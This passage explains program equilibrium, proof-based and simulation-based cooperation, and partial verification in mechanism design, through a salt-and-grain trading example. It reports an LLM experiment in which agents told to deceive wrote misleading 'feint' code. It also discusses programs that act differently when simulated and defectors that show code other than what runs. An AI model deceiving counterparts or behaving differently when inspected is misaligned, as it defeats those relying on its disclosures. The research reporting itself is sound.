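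The result depends on which action needs a proof. The reverse program keeps only if it can prove that the other keeps, and otherwise sends. The same Löbian argument now yields a proof that it keeps when it reads its copy, so two copies get 0 each, even though the program looks more generous. Duclaux and colleagues settled an open problem by proving that it does even worse against the original proof-searcher. Swapping the two actions throughout turns one program into the other, and they use this symmetry to show that the two must act in opposite ways when they meet. The proof-searcher never sends to a program that keeps, so it must keep while the reverse program sends and gets −1.

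Several kinds of opponent cause trouble for the proof-searcher, including honest cooperators whose cooperation is hard to prove. Duclaux and colleagues describe a program that looks for a proof that it is facing one particular opponent, the reverse program, and sends if it finds none. It sends to the proof-searcher, but only because its own search fails. To predict this, the proof-searcher needs a proof of at most *k* symbols that a search through all proofs of up to *k* symbols finds nothing. Whether such a short proof exists is an open question in logic. If it does not, the proof-searcher keeps and gets 3, while the honest cooperator gets −1.

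Another problem is that it may be difficult or impossible to prove anything about the output of a large neural network, as Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer (2024) point out in *Characterising Simulation-Based Program Equilibria*. A spiteful author can also write a program that sends to everyone except the proof-searcher, which then gets 0 from that program. Every program has this second problem, since someone could always write an opponent that singles it out.

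The proof-searcher also sends to a program that always sends, even though it could get 3 by keeping. Barasz and colleagues consider this a flaw and propose PrudentBot, which also requires a proof that the other program would keep when facing a program that always keeps. PrudentBot looks for this extra proof in a slightly stronger proof system, because otherwise it could not cooperate with its own copy. Duclaux and colleagues find that when proofs have a length limit, whether PrudentBot cooperates with its copy depends on the same open question about short proofs.

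### Simulating the other program

Running the other program is a more obvious way to find out what it will do. But if each program begins by running the other, each simulation starts another and neither program ever finishes.

In 2019 Caspar Oesterheld published a simple solution, which Cooper and colleagues describe. With a small probability *ε*, the program sends without simulating the other program. Otherwise it simulates the other program playing against it and copies the result. When two such programs play each other, the salt trader's program may simulate the grain trader's, which may in turn simulate hers, and so on. Each simulated program has a probability *ε* of sending without running another simulation, so the chain eventually ends. The last program in the chain sends and every program before it copies that choice, so both real programs send. With *ε* = 0.05, the chain contains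 19 simulations on average.

Suppose the grain trader submits a program that sends with probability *x* instead. The salt trader's program then sends with probability *ε* + (1 − *ε*)*x*, and his expected payoff is

3[*ε* + (1 − *ε*)*x*] − *x* = 3*ε* + (2 − 3*ε*)*x*.

As long as *ε* is below 2/3, this is highest at *x* = 1, where he gets 2, so two simulators are in equilibrium. But on average, a program that always keeps still gets 3*ε* from a simulator, which loses *ε*. A smaller *ε* reduces this loss but makes the chain of simulations longer.

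The simulator can handle a program that nobody understands, as long as it can run that program. But with more than two players, each simulation may start two more. If *ε* is below 1/2, each simulation starts more than one new simulation on average, and the process may never finish. A program could instead simulate just one of the other players, chosen at random. But if that player defects, the program may be unable to tell whether that player defected first or was punishing the third.

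Cooper and colleagues solve this by giving all the programs a shared sequence of random numbers, which determines in advance how deep the simulations go. Simulation-based programs can reach essentially all the payoffs in the folk theorem with this shared randomness, but not without it. The calculation also assumes that running the other program uses no resources and that the program behaves the same way in a simulation as in the actual interaction.

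The table shows the salt trader's average payoff in the sack game for each of the three programs, with *ε* = 0.05 and *k* large. The reworded copy is the same kind of program, worded differently.

| Her program | Identical copy | Reworded copy | Always sends | Always keeps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copy-checker | 2 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Proof-searcher | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| Simulator | 2 | 2 | 2 | −0.05 |

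### What a sound proof guarantees

The proof-searcher never sends to a program that keeps. Duclaux and colleagues derive this from the soundness of the proof system, which means that every sentence the system proves is true. Its axioms are the standard axioms of arithmetic and one axiom about the symbols for the two actions. The system is sound because the natural numbers satisfy all these axioms and each logical step from true sentences gives another true sentence.

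The salt trader's proof-searcher sends only after it proves that program B will send when B reads it. The proof system is sound, so if the proof-searcher sends, B does too. The salt trader therefore can't get −1, and B's owner can't get 3. The most that anyone can get against the proof-searcher is 2, so nobody gains by deviating from a pair of proof-searchers.

This argument holds even if B's author is dishonest or writes unclear code. Convoluted code may cause the search to fail, but then the proof-searcher keeps. A deceiver who obscures his program can lose the exchange, but he can't get the salt without giving something in return. Lowering the limit *k* makes the proof-searcher miss more opportunities to cooperate, but it never makes it cooperate with a defector.

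What the proof establishes, however, is a fact about the text of B. If the grain trader submits a copy of the proof-searcher but another program operates his gate, the salt trader's program finds a valid proof of a true sentence about the text it has read, and she still loses her salt. Checking the proof again would not help her, because it contains no mistake. To apply the guarantee to the agent she is dealing with, she needs three further assumptions:

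- **Faithful disclosure.** The program that she reads is the program that will act. The grain trader's false copy violates this.
- **No change after inspection.** He cannot edit or replace the program between the moment she reads it and the moment it acts.
- **No action outside the program.** What the program prints determines what happens to the sack. If he can call the cart back after the gate has opened, the program may have kept its word while he keeps the grain.

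If any of these assumptions fails, he can gain by cheating, and the pair of proof-searchers is no longer an equilibrium. The copy-checker and the simulator need the same assumptions. In each case, the threat of punishment works only if changing what he does also changes what the other side reads. Duclaux and colleagues use the term "undetectable deviation" for a change that leaves the other side's information the same.

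Tennenholtz builds the first two assumptions into the game by having a single computer receive and run the files. But he notes that a different authority may carry out the chosen actions, in which case the third assumption depends on that authority. Barasz and colleagues say that their results do not yet imply that intelligent, rational agents will cooperate in a single Prisoner's Dilemma. They rank the perfectly reliable exchange of source code first among their model's artificial features, ahead of the extremely long computations.

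### Which programs survive competition

Even under these assumptions, there are many program equilibria. To see which ones might arise, Duclaux and colleagues studied a set of eight programs, using the payoffs from the sack game. One always sends and another always keeps, regardless of the opponent. Two more are the proof-searcher and its reverse. The remaining four run the opponent against fixed test partners. One of these, named after the strategy tit-for-tat, checks how the opponent treats an unconditional cooperator and then treats the opponent the same way.

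The searches would take too long to run in practice, so the researchers proved what each program would do against each other program. They then checked the results with Lean, a program that verifies mathematical proofs. The outcomes of two pairings involving the proof-searcher depend on the open question about short proofs. In the main analysis, the researchers assume that the short proofs do not exist.

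Players could also choose programs at random, and the equilibria fell into three groups:

| Group | Programs in use | Probability that both send | Payoff to each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full cooperation | The proof-searcher, alone or mixed with the unconditional cooperator, the tit-for-tat program or both | 1 | 2 |
| Partial cooperation | The unconditional cooperator (1/2) and two of the testing programs (1/3 and 1/6) | 11/18 | 1.5 |
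| Full defection | The unconditional defector, alone or mixed with one testing program | 0 | 0 |

The proof-searcher appears in every fully cooperative equilibrium, with a probability of at least 1/9. The reason is easiest to see in a mixture of proof-searchers and unconditional cooperators. An unconditional defector gets 3 against a cooperator and 0 against a proof-searcher. If two thirds of its opponents are unconditional cooperators, the defector averages 2, the same as everyone else. If the share were any larger, the defector would do better than the others, so unconditional cooperators depend on there being enough proof-searchers to deter defection.

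The researchers then simulated populations in which a program becomes more common when it earns more than average. They started 1,000 populations with random shares of the eight programs, and all reached full cooperation, although full defection is also an equilibrium. In 955 populations, the proof-searcher survived alongside both the unconditional cooperator and the tit-for-tat program. In 8, it was the only survivor.

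Full cooperation became slightly less common, at 97.5% of populations, when the researchers added two programs that each cooperate with everyone except one specific target. Against the program that targets the proof-searcher, the unconditional defector scores 3 and the proof-searcher scores 0, which helps defectors when proof-searchers are rare. With the original eight programs and the opposite answer to the open question, 95.9% of populations reached full cooperation.

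These are strong results for cooperation, but they come from a small set of hand-picked programs. The proof-searcher also makes up an eighth of a random starting population on average, which is a large share for such a complex program. Every program in the set reads its opponent's true code, so the simulations don't include a defector that can display the proof-searcher's code as its own. Such a defector would get 3 from each real proof-searcher.

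### Language models that write and read programs

Programs that people use are rarely simple enough for formal proof, so a trader might ask a language model to read the other side's code. *Evaluating LLMs in Open-Source Games* (Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner, 2025) tested how well models do this, using 239 strategies for the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma from a public software library. The models had to predict from the source code whether each strategy would cooperate in all ten rounds against an opponent that always cooperates.

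The researchers presented the code in three forms: as published, with the comments removed and the class names replaced, and with all names replaced by meaningless strings. OpenAI's o4-mini scored highest, at 87.6%, 88.0% and 84.2% respectively. Some models did worse than guessing when they had to answer at once but much better when they could reason first. Mistral Small, for example, rose from 40.2% to 79.7% on the published code. Strategies that involve randomness were harder to predict. The models date from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones would probably do better.

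Replacing the names removes helpful labels but does not make the code misleading. The researchers altered the strategies with an automatic tool and told the models so, whereas an author who wants to deceive can write code that appears to do one thing and does another. The question was also easier than the one the salt trader faces, because unconditional cooperators, conditional cooperators and strategies that defect in round eleven all count as cooperative in this test. And while a sound proof is never wrong about the code, even the best model misjudged about one strategy in eight.

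In a second experiment, Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner had agents based on the model Kimi K2 write programs to play against each other. Each match had ten stages. In each stage, the programs played ten rounds of a game, and each received the other's code as input. Between stages, the agents could rewrite their programs after seeing the opponent's previous program and the results so far. One game was a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. The other was the Coin Game, in which two players move around a grid and can collect coins of either player's colour. When a player takes a coin of the other's colour, the other player loses points.

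Each agent was told to maximise its payoff, to do so without deceiving or exploiting anyone, or to use deception where it helped, including in how it presented its code. Another model, GPT-4o, then classified the programs. The agents told to use deception made the most attempts at exploitation, and only they often wrote feints, programs that seemed designed mainly to mislead the opponent. The cooperative agents mostly wrote defences.

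The deceptive agents took only moderate advantage of the cooperative ones, and they did not clearly outperform their opponents overall. It is hard to tell how convincing their feints were, because the judge, GPT-4o, read each agent's private description of its strategy as well as its code. The opponent saw only the code, so it might have missed feints that the judge recognised easily.

Code-reading also contributed less to cooperation in these matches than the set-up suggests. The programs used the opponent's code most in the first stage and much less afterwards. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, agents settled on simple variants of tit-for-tat, which respond to the opponent's moves in earlier rounds. These strategies need repeated play, so the traders, who exchange sacks only once, could not use them.

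Sistla and Kleiman-Weiner also projected from the average payoffs which kinds of agent would spread in a large population. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, populations of cooperative agents and populations of deceptive agents were both stable. In the Coin Game, the plain payoff-maximisers took over. The deceptive agents could write misleading code, but the code they submitted was always the code that ran, so they could not show the opponent one program and play another.

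## What it means to assume that some lies are impossible

In the program game, only the rules stop a trader from showing one program and playing another. Outside the game, a grain trader whose program always keeps can easily copy out the text of a proof-searcher, so the text alone is cheap talk. It is evidence of how he decides only if something stops him from showing a program that isn't his. Economists have a general way to specify which false messages an agent can send, and it shows how much a model gains by ruling some of them out.

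### Message sets that depend on the sender

*Partially Verifiable Information and Mechanism Design* (Green and Laffont, 1986) studies a principal who must make a decision that affects an agent without knowing the agent's type, which is whatever the agent knows about itself that bears on the decision. An agent of type θ can send only the messages in a set M(θ). Each message is a claim to be some type, and M(θ) always includes θ, so every agent can tell the truth. The principal announces which decision will follow each message, and the agent then sends the message in M(θ) that leads to the decision it likes best.

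In the example of the sacks, suppose the salt trader moves first. She is the principal, and she decides whether to send her salt. The grain trader's type is his decision procedure, which determines what he does once the salt arrives. M(θ) is the set of procedures that a trader with procedure θ can pass for.

If M(θ) contains every type, whatever θ is, the model describes cheap talk, and the salt trader learns no more from a message than she did from the letters. If M(θ) contains only θ, nobody can misstate his type, and the model describes perfect inspection. Faithful disclosure assumes that the program shown is the program that will act, so it is a case of perfect inspection.

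In many situations, agents can tell some lies but not others. *Project selection with partially verifiable information* (2020) deals with agents who can hide favourable evidence but can't fabricate it. A job applicant with three diplomas, for instance, can pass for someone with two but not for someone with four.

### A false claim that does no harm

Suppose there are three types of grain trader:

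| Procedure | Response to the salt | Can pass for |
|---|---|---|
| Defector | Keeps the grain | Defector, illegible cooperator |
| Illegible cooperator | Sends the grain | Illegible cooperator, legible cooperator |
| Legible cooperator | Sends the grain | Legible cooperator |

This pattern comes from an example by Green and Laffont, which *Mechanism Design with Partially Verifiable Information* (Strausz, 2017) analyzes in detail. Suppose a legible cooperator has code that anyone can follow, while an illegible cooperator's code is so tangled that a reader can't tell it from a tangled defector's. Suppose also that legible cooperators carry an auditor's certificate, and that the auditor would give the same certificate to any program that cooperates. An illegible cooperator can then get a certificate and present itself as legible, but a defector can't.

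Suppose the three types are equally common. If the salt trader sends her salt only to those who claim to be legible cooperators, both kinds of cooperator make that claim and the defector can't. She gets 2 from two thirds of the traders and 0 from the rest, an average of 4/3. This is the best possible result for her, even though the illegible cooperators have lied about their type.

She cannot get the same result from a rule that gives everyone a reason to be truthful. An illegible cooperator will admit to being one only if doing so also gets them the salt. But defectors can make the same claim, so they would get the salt too, and her average would fall to 1.

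This is a failure of the revelation principle, one of the main tools for analysing such problems. The principle holds that whatever a principal can achieve with some rule, she can also achieve with a rule under which agents report their types truthfully. With cheap talk the proof is simple. If one type used to gain by claiming to be another, the principal can make the same decision when that type tells the truth. This gives nobody a new opportunity, because everyone could already make the false claim. But in the example, a defector can say "illegible cooperator" but not "legible cooperator", so if the principal gives the salt to anyone who says "illegible cooperator", the defector can get it too.

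Green and Laffont showed that the principle holds under the nested range condition, which says that if θ can pass for θ′, then θ can also pass for everything θ′ can pass for. In symbols, if θ′ is in M(θ), then M(θ′) is a subset of M(θ). Cheap talk, perfect inspection and the diplomas all satisfy the condition. The three traders violate it, because the defector can pass for the illegible cooperator, who can pass for the legible one, but the defector can't pass for the legible one.

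Without the condition, a principal can't limit her search to truthful rules. *Automated Mechanism Design for Classification with Partial Verification* (2021) proves that finding the best rule is then NP-hard, even when there are only two possible decisions and all agents want the same thing, as every grain trader wants the salt. NP-hard means that no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time. The salt trader can find the rule by hand when there are three types, but she might not be able to when there are thousands of possible programs.

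Economists disagree about how often the nested range condition holds. Bull and Watson (2002), in *Hard Evidence and Mechanism Design*, argue that a counterpart they call evidentiary normality is common in practice. Evidentiary normality requires each type to have one presentation that proves as much as everything the type could show. Anyone who is free to hand over all his documents at once meets this requirement. Singh and Wittman (2001), in *Implementation with partial verification*, suggest that the nested range condition may be too restrictive.

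Limited time is one reason normality can fail. Ben-Porath, Dekel and Lipman (2025), in *Evidence in Games and Mechanisms*, imagine a pianist who can play both classical music and blues but has time for only one piece. Whichever she plays, a listener can't rule out that she can play nothing else. A salt trader with time to run only one test on a program has the same difficulty.

### Separating the claim from the evidence

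Strausz argues that the revelation principle fails only because the model treats what an agent claims and what it shows as a single message. He separates them. The grain trader first says which type he is, and he can say anything. The salt trader's rule then specifies what the grain trader must show to get the salt. If he says "illegible cooperator", he must produce the auditor's certificate. An illegible cooperator can now tell the truth and still get the salt, whereas a defector who makes the same claim can't produce the certificate. Strausz compares the defector to a man with $10 in his pocket, who can say that he has $20 but can't take $20 out. He proves that the revelation principle holds in general with rules of this kind.

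The same traders get the salt as before, and they show the same certificate. The only change is that the certificate no longer counts as a statement about legibility. So whether the illegible cooperator lied depended on the message's label in the model. The salt trader needs to know which types can produce the certificate, not how the message is labelled.

Strausz assumes that the principal can make the decision depend on a particular piece of evidence, and he concedes that this may be too coercive in some settings, since many legal systems recognise a right to remain silent. Bull and Watson treat showing evidence as the agent's choice. In their example, an archaeologist who may have found a rare coin can produce it or hide it, and nobody can search every place where it might be. According to Schweighofer-Kodritsch and Strausz, in *Principled Mechanism Design with Evidence*, control over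 the presentation of evidence is valuable in general but adds nothing under some conditions.

One such condition is that the principal has a response that every type dislikes, because she can then use it against anyone who shows the wrong thing. The salt trader can keep her salt, which leaves every type with 0 instead of 2 or 3.

*Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments* (2026) extends the revelation principle with partial verification to AI agents that interact over time. It adds that the principle concerns private information, not whether anyone can observe the agent's action.

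### Hard evidence and what silence reveals

Ben-Porath and colleagues define evidence as hard information that establishes facts regardless of the presenter's incentives. In their model, a message proves only that its sender is one of the types able to send it. A deed with someone's name on it proves that the person either has owned a house or has obtained a forged deed. It proves ownership only if the modeller assumes there are no forgers. Likewise, a printout of a cooperative program proves that the agent showing it either has that program or can show a program other than its own.

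Evidence may also be able to prove a claim true but not prove it false. Someone who can play the piano can prove it by playing a sonata, but someone who can't play can't prove that, because a pianist could also bang on the keys and pretend.

When people can prove what they know, others can also learn from their silence. In 1981 the economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom independently showed that this can reveal everyone's information, even that of people who prove nothing. Suppose that workers have a productivity of 1, 2 or 3, in equal numbers, and that each can either prove the exact figure or say nothing. Employers pay each worker the productivity they expect. If everyone stayed silent, the wage would be 2, so the best workers would prove that their productivity is 3. The workers still silent would then average 1.5, so those with a productivity of 2 would prove it too. Only the least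 productive would stay silent, and employers would correctly assume the worst about anyone who did. This process is called unravelling.

Unravelling is less certain in the sack game, because the salt trader either sends her sack or keeps it. Suppose half the grain traders are conditional cooperators who can prove it, and the other half are defectors. In one equilibrium, nobody proves anything and she sends her salt, because sending earns her 0.5 on average. The cooperators already get the salt, so they have no reason to prove anything, and the defectors get 3. In another equilibrium, she keeps her salt from anyone who is silent, all the cooperators prove themselves, and she averages 1. A message that defectors can't fake therefore helps her only if she refuses to send salt without it.

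Some honest agents may have no proof to offer, a possibility the accounting researcher Ronald Dye studied in 1985. If half the workers at each level of productivity lack evidence, the wage for silence settles at 1.75. Workers who can prove a productivity of 2 or 3 do so, while those who could prove a productivity of 1 stay silent and earn more because employers can't distinguish them from better workers who lack evidence.

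Illegible cooperators without a certificate are in the same position as the better of these silent workers. Suppose again that half the grain traders are cooperators and that those with proof use it. If three quarters of the cooperators have proof, only a fifth of the silent traders are cooperators. The salt trader needs at least a third to break even, so she turns them all away, including the cooperators. If only a quarter of the cooperators have proof, three sevenths of the silent traders are cooperators, so she trades with all of them and loses salt to the defectors. Wider access to proof can therefore protect her from defectors while shutting out the cooperators who still lack it.

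### Tests that a liar sometimes passes

With Green and Laffont's sets, each false claim is either possible or impossible. Ball and Kattwinkel (2025), in *Probabilistic verification in mechanism design*, instead use a probability α(θ′|θ) that type θ passes as type θ′, which they call the authentication rate. If every value is 0 or 1, the model reduces to Green and Laffont's. In the sack game, the detection rate is the probability that the salt trader recognises a defector, so a defector passes as a cooperator with probability one minus that rate. A genuine cooperator passes with probability one minus the false-alarm rate.

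These probabilities depend on what the principal asks for. A tangled defector who claims to be an illegible cooperator always passes if the salt trader checks whether his code is tangled, but never passes if she asks for the certificate. Ball and Kattwinkel give an example with three types, in which A can pass for B, B for C, and C for A. A principal who wants to reward A and B but not C must reward whoever passes as B. If she wants to reward B and C but not A, she must reward whoever passes as C. She therefore cannot use the same test for B in both cases.

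For this reason they start from a set of pass–fail tests. The agent makes a claim, the principal chooses a test, and the agent privately decides whether to try. The principal sees the result but can't tell a deliberate failure from a real one. Tests can therefore identify agents who can do something, but not agents who can't. Suppose the salt trader had a test that only a program able to cheat could pass. If a program failed, she still couldn't conclude that it was unable to cheat, because it might have failed on purpose.

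Some tests make others unnecessary. Suppose cooperators pass one test with probability 0.9 and defectors pass it with probability 0.2, while for a second test the probabilities are 0.7 and 0.3. If the salt trader uses the first test and ignores two in nine passes at random, cooperators succeed with probability 0.7, as they would on the second, but defectors succeed with probability about 0.16 instead of 0.3. So she never needs the second test to check a claim to be a cooperator. Ball and Kattwinkel show that if each type has a test that is best in this sense at telling it from all the others, the principal loses nothing by always using that test to check claims to be that type. She can then treat the authentication rates as fixed. The condition that fixed rates must meet generalises the nested range condition.

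They apply this to a seller who can imperfectly check which group of customers a buyer belongs to. As the checks improve from useless to perfect, the seller's best pricing scheme changes smoothly from the one for unverifiable claims to one that captures the whole gain from trade. For this seller, assuming that false claims never succeed is therefore a good approximation when they rarely do.

### Disclosing on condition

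In these examples, honest agents lose nothing by proving what they are. But disclosure can also expose a weakness. DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023), in *Commitment Games with Conditional Information Disclosure*, adapt an example in which country 1 offers country 2 a share of a disputed territory, and the two go to war if country 2 refuses. Only country 2 knows whether its army is weak or strong. Country 2 also has a weak point, which country 1 would attack if it knew the location. Inspectors assessing the army would also find the weak point.

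Suppose the territory is worth 1, war costs each side 0.1, and country 2 would win with probability 0.3 if weak and 0.7 if strong. A weak country 2 then expects 0.2 from war and a strong one expects 0.6. If country 1 thinks the chance that country 2 is strong is below two thirds, its best offer is 0.2, which only a weak country 2 accepts, so a strong one goes to war. If a strong country 2 admitted the inspectors, they would confirm its strength and country 1 would offer 0.6. But that offer is no better than war, and country 1 would then attack the weak point, so a strong country 2 keeps the inspectors out.

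DiGiovanni and Clifton solve this by letting each player commit to a rule for disclosing information as well as a rule for acting, and by letting both rules depend on the other player's commitment. Country 2 admits the inspectors only if country 1 has committed to offer 0.7 if country 2 is strong and not to exploit the weak point. A strong country 2 then gets 0.7 instead of 0.6, and country 1 gets 0.3 instead of the 0.2 it would expect from war.

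They also prove a folk theorem. With such commitments, players can reach in equilibrium any feasible payoffs that leave each player, whatever its type, at least as well off as if the others punished it. If a player submits a different commitment, the others tell it nothing and punish it.

The theorem needs a veracity assumption, which stipulates that agents can't send certain false messages. Here, a player may disclose its type or stay silent, but it can't lie about it. A weak country 2 would otherwise pose as a strong one to get 0.7. In 2013 the economist Françoise Forges proved a similar theorem for players who can make conditional commitments but can't verify each other's private information. She had to exclude every agreement that would tempt one type to pose as another. DiGiovanni and Clifton can include these agreements because their players can't lie about their types.

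Conditional disclosure isn't always necessary. In *Commitment games with conditional information revelation* (2022), a longer version of the work, DiGiovanni and Clifton consider a country 2 that could prove its strength without exposing its weak point. A strong country would do so at once, so silence would reveal weakness, and the information would unravel without any conditions on disclosure. The condition matters when an agent can't separate what it wants to prove from what it needs to hide. An AI agent might have this problem if it had to share its entire code or all the parameters of a neural network.

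DiGiovanni and Clifton also describe a program that carries out these commitments by extending the simulator. Like the simulator, it lets a player gain a little by deviating, at most about 11% of the game's highest payoff if the chance of skipping the check is 5%. The programs must not be able to detect how deep in the chain of simulations they are. Otherwise a program could cooperate when simulated and defect in the real game.

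This program also depends on faithful disclosure, and DiGiovanni and Clifton acknowledge that an agent would have to show that the code it shares really governs its behaviour. To protect private information, they suggest that copies of the agents could inspect each other in a sealed environment and report only the results. But the original agents would still have to act as their copies' code prescribes. DiGiovanni and Clifton present the framework as an idealised standard that current institutions and AI systems do not meet.

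### Four reasons why a lie might be impossible

A modeler can leave a false message out of M(θ) without giving a reason. The claim that a defector cannot pass for a cooperator could mean any of four things, each with different implications.

The defector may have no way to produce the message. An archaeologist who hasn't found the coin can't put it on the table, and a sound proof system can't prove that a program sends if the program actually keeps. In such cases the salt trader can rely on the message whatever the defector's motives or payoffs, including the value of the salt. But she has to be right about what he can do, and a list of types can easily omit the one that matters, as the possibility of a forged deed shows. His abilities must also stay fixed. In the models above, a defector can't work to enlarge the set of procedures he can pass for.

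Alternatively, he may be able to send the false message, but she always recognises it. Lying then gains him nothing, as long as she checks his claim before she sends the salt. He may still try it, because he gets 0 whether he admits to being a defector or is caught claiming to be a cooperator, so she has to keep checking every claim.

A lie may also carry a penalty larger than anything the liar could gain. Strausz uses this idea to treat an impossible message as a possible one that carries a penalty. He follows the game theorist John Harsanyi, who argued that it makes no difference to the analysis whether a player lacks a strategy or would never use it. A finite penalty equal to the gap between the best and worst payoffs, which is 4 in the sack game, is enough. A defector gains only 3 by passing for a cooperator, so any penalty above 3 deters him. Like the penalty for breaking a promise,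 a fixed penalty for lying stops deterring him once the stakes are high enough.

Much weaker deterrents to lying can work when someone designs the rules around them. Ben-Porath and Lipman (2012) find that their results for a planner who collects evidence from several agents still hold if forgery has any positive cost. Holden, Kartik and Tercieux (2012), in *Simple Mechanisms and Preferences for Honesty*, get truthful reports from an arbitrarily small preference for honesty if the planner can punish one player without affecting another. Both results rely on a planner, which two traders who deal directly with each other don't have.

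Finally, the modeller may have set the lie aside in order to study something else. DiGiovanni and Clifton do this openly, to find out how much cooperation is possible at best. Their theorem supports the conclusion that agents could reach these agreements if they couldn't tell these lies. Excluding the lies also helps to locate other problems. If agents in the model still fail to cooperate, for example because they settle on a bad equilibrium, those lies can't be the cause. But the theorem gives the salt trader no reason to trust a particular grain trader until someone shows that his lie is impossible for one of the other reasons. In Tennenholtz's program game, the single computer makes the lie impossible, but for traders who each run their own program, faithful disclosure is still only an assumption.

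## When a defector can look like a cooperator

Suppose disclosure need not be faithful, so the grain trader can show one program while another operates his gate. Schlegel and Sun (2025) note in *Conditional Recall* that program equilibrium runs into problems when one side cannot fully inspect the other's code, or when the owner can change it after the inspection. The code that the salt trader reads is then only evidence of which program will act, and whether cooperation remains an equilibrium depends on how reliable that evidence is.

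### Beliefs instead of code

Duclaux and colleagues model imperfect disclosure by giving each program a belief instead of the other side's code. The belief assigns a probability to each program that the other side might have submitted. A transparency map, τ, determines which belief goes with which program. If the grain trader submits program B, the salt trader's program receives τ(B) and has to decide using only that.

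If τ(B) always gives probability 1 to B, the model is the program game with faithful disclosure. If τ(B) is the same for every B, the salt trader's program gets no information about the other program, and choosing a program amounts to choosing whether to send. Most real cases lie in between. A trader may know only which company built the other program, or may have questioned it without seeing its code.

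The proof-searcher loses its guarantee here because the program it proves something about may not be the one that operates the grain trader's gate.

Mutual defection, by contrast, remains an equilibrium under every transparency map. If both programs always keep, neither reacts to what it receives, so neither owner can change the other side's action by submitting a different program.

### Deviations that leave no trace

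A player has undetectable deviations if he can change what his program does without changing what the other player observes. More exactly, for every program he might submit, every belief it might receive and every action, there must be some program that looks the same to the other player as the original and takes that action on receiving that belief.

For example, suppose each trader puts a red or a blue seal on their program, and the other side's program sees only the seal. A program then consists of one of two seals and one of four rules for what to do on seeing red or blue, so there are eight programs. The traders might agree by letter to use red seals and to send goods only to a program with a red seal. But if the grain trader uses a red-sealed program that keeps its grain, the other side's program still sees a red seal.

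Duclaux and colleagues prove that if both players have undetectable deviations, the outcomes of pure program equilibria are exactly the pure Nash equilibria of the original game. An equilibrium is pure if each player submits one particular program instead of choosing one at random. To see why the result holds, suppose the grain trader's program A and the salt trader's program B are in equilibrium, and that he takes action *a* and she takes action *b*.

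1. Let *x* be the grain trader's best reply to *b* in the original game.
2. By assumption, some program A′ looks the same to her as A and takes action *x* on receiving the belief that A received about B.
3. B receives the same belief about A′ as it did about A, so it still takes action *b*.
4. By switching to A′, he would therefore get the payoff of *x* against *b*. Since A and B are in equilibrium, this is no more than he gets from *a* against *b*, so *a* is also a best reply to *b*.
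5. The same argument with the roles exchanged shows that *b* is a best reply to *a*. The pair of actions is therefore a Nash equilibrium.

Conversely, any pure Nash equilibrium of the original game is the outcome of a program equilibrium. Each player submits a program that takes the equilibrium action whatever belief it receives. Neither player can then change the other's action, so neither gains by switching programs. In the sack game, the only Nash equilibrium is for both traders to keep, so that is also the only outcome of a pure program equilibrium.

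The first four steps use only the grain trader's deviations, so they prove a one-sided version of the theorem. If one player has undetectable deviations, that player's action in any pure program equilibrium is a best reply to the other's action. This is enough to end cooperation in the sack game. If only the grain trader can disguise his program, he keeps his grain in every pure equilibrium. The salt trader would then get −1 by sending, but could get at least 0 by submitting a program that always keeps, so she doesn't send either, even if her own program is completely transparent.

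Duclaux and colleagues state the theorem for two players who choose from a finite set of programs. With three or more players, the substitute would have to look the same to all the other players. The restriction to a finite set matters because the definition of undetectable deviations requires every group of programs that look alike to contain at least one program for each action. With eight programs and two actions, the other side can therefore distinguish at most four groups. If it can tell all eight programs apart, nobody has undetectable deviations. But owners who can write any program have many more chances to find a look-alike.

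The restriction to pure equilibria matters because the definition guarantees only a substitute that takes the right action on *one* belief. If the salt trader chooses her program at random, the grain trader's program may receive any of several beliefs, and the substitute might do worse on the others. In the sack game, a simpler condition also covers random choices, namely that every program has a look-alike that always keeps. The owner of any program that sometimes sends would then gain by submitting its look-alike, so nobody ever sends in equilibrium, for the same reason that promises by letter failed.

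### How often the other side must recognise a disguised defector

Most disguises fail some of the time. Suppose the salt trader's program recognises a disguised defector with probability *q*, the detection rate. The program keeps the salt if it recognises a defector and sends the salt otherwise. The other trader's program, if he is honest, treats her the same way.

A disguised defector gets the salt with probability 1 − *q* and gives nothing for it, so he earns 3(1 − *q*) on average. A genuine conditional cooperator earns 2. The defector therefore does no better than the cooperator if

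3(1 − *q*) ≤ 2, or *q* ≥ 1/3.

So two honest traders are in equilibrium even if two out of three disguised defectors would go undetected. At *q* = 0 the disguise is perfect and cooperation fails, as the theorem implies. The model in *Translucent Players* (2016) has the same limiting case. Its players believe that each of the others will independently detect a deviation with some probability, and if that probability is 0, the model reduces to the standard game.

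The threshold of one third is the cost of sending a sack divided by the gain from receiving one. With cost *c*, gain *V* and detection rate *q*, a disguised defector would earn *V*(1 − *q*) and a cooperator *V* − *c*, so cooperation would need *q* ≥ *c*/*V*. Because only this ratio matters, the required detection rate would still be 1/3 if the traders exchanged ten sacks instead of one, although a penalty for breaking a promise would have to be ten times as large. When the gains from trade are small, detection has to be very reliable. If a received sack were worth 1.1 and sending one cost 1, the traders would need to recognise at least ten out of eleven disguised defectors.

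A penalty can also supplement a detector. If a defector who is caught loses *L* as well as the salt, he earns 3(1 − *q*) − *qL*, and the threshold falls to 1/(3 + *L*). With a penalty of 2, detecting one defector in five is enough.

Detectors also make the opposite mistake and take a genuine conditional cooperator for a defector. Suppose that the false-alarm rate *f* is the same for both traders and that their false alarms are independent. In an honest pair, each trader then sends with probability 1 − *f*. Each pays 1 with that probability and receives a sack worth 3 with that probability, so each earns

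3(1 − *f*) − (1 − *f*) = 2(1 − *f*).

A disguised defector still earns 3(1 − *q*). Cooperation is therefore an equilibrium if 3(1 − *q*) ≤ 2(1 − *f*), which gives

*q* ≥ (1 + 2*f*)/3.

| False-alarm rate *f* | An honest trader earns | Required detection rate *q* |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2 | 1/3 |
| 0.1 | 1.8 | 0.4 |
| 0.25 | 1.5 | 0.5 |

False alarms destroy some honest exchanges, which reduces the benefit of honesty and makes defection more tempting. If the detector flags defectors and cooperators equally often, the condition fails for any *f* below 1, however high the detection rate.

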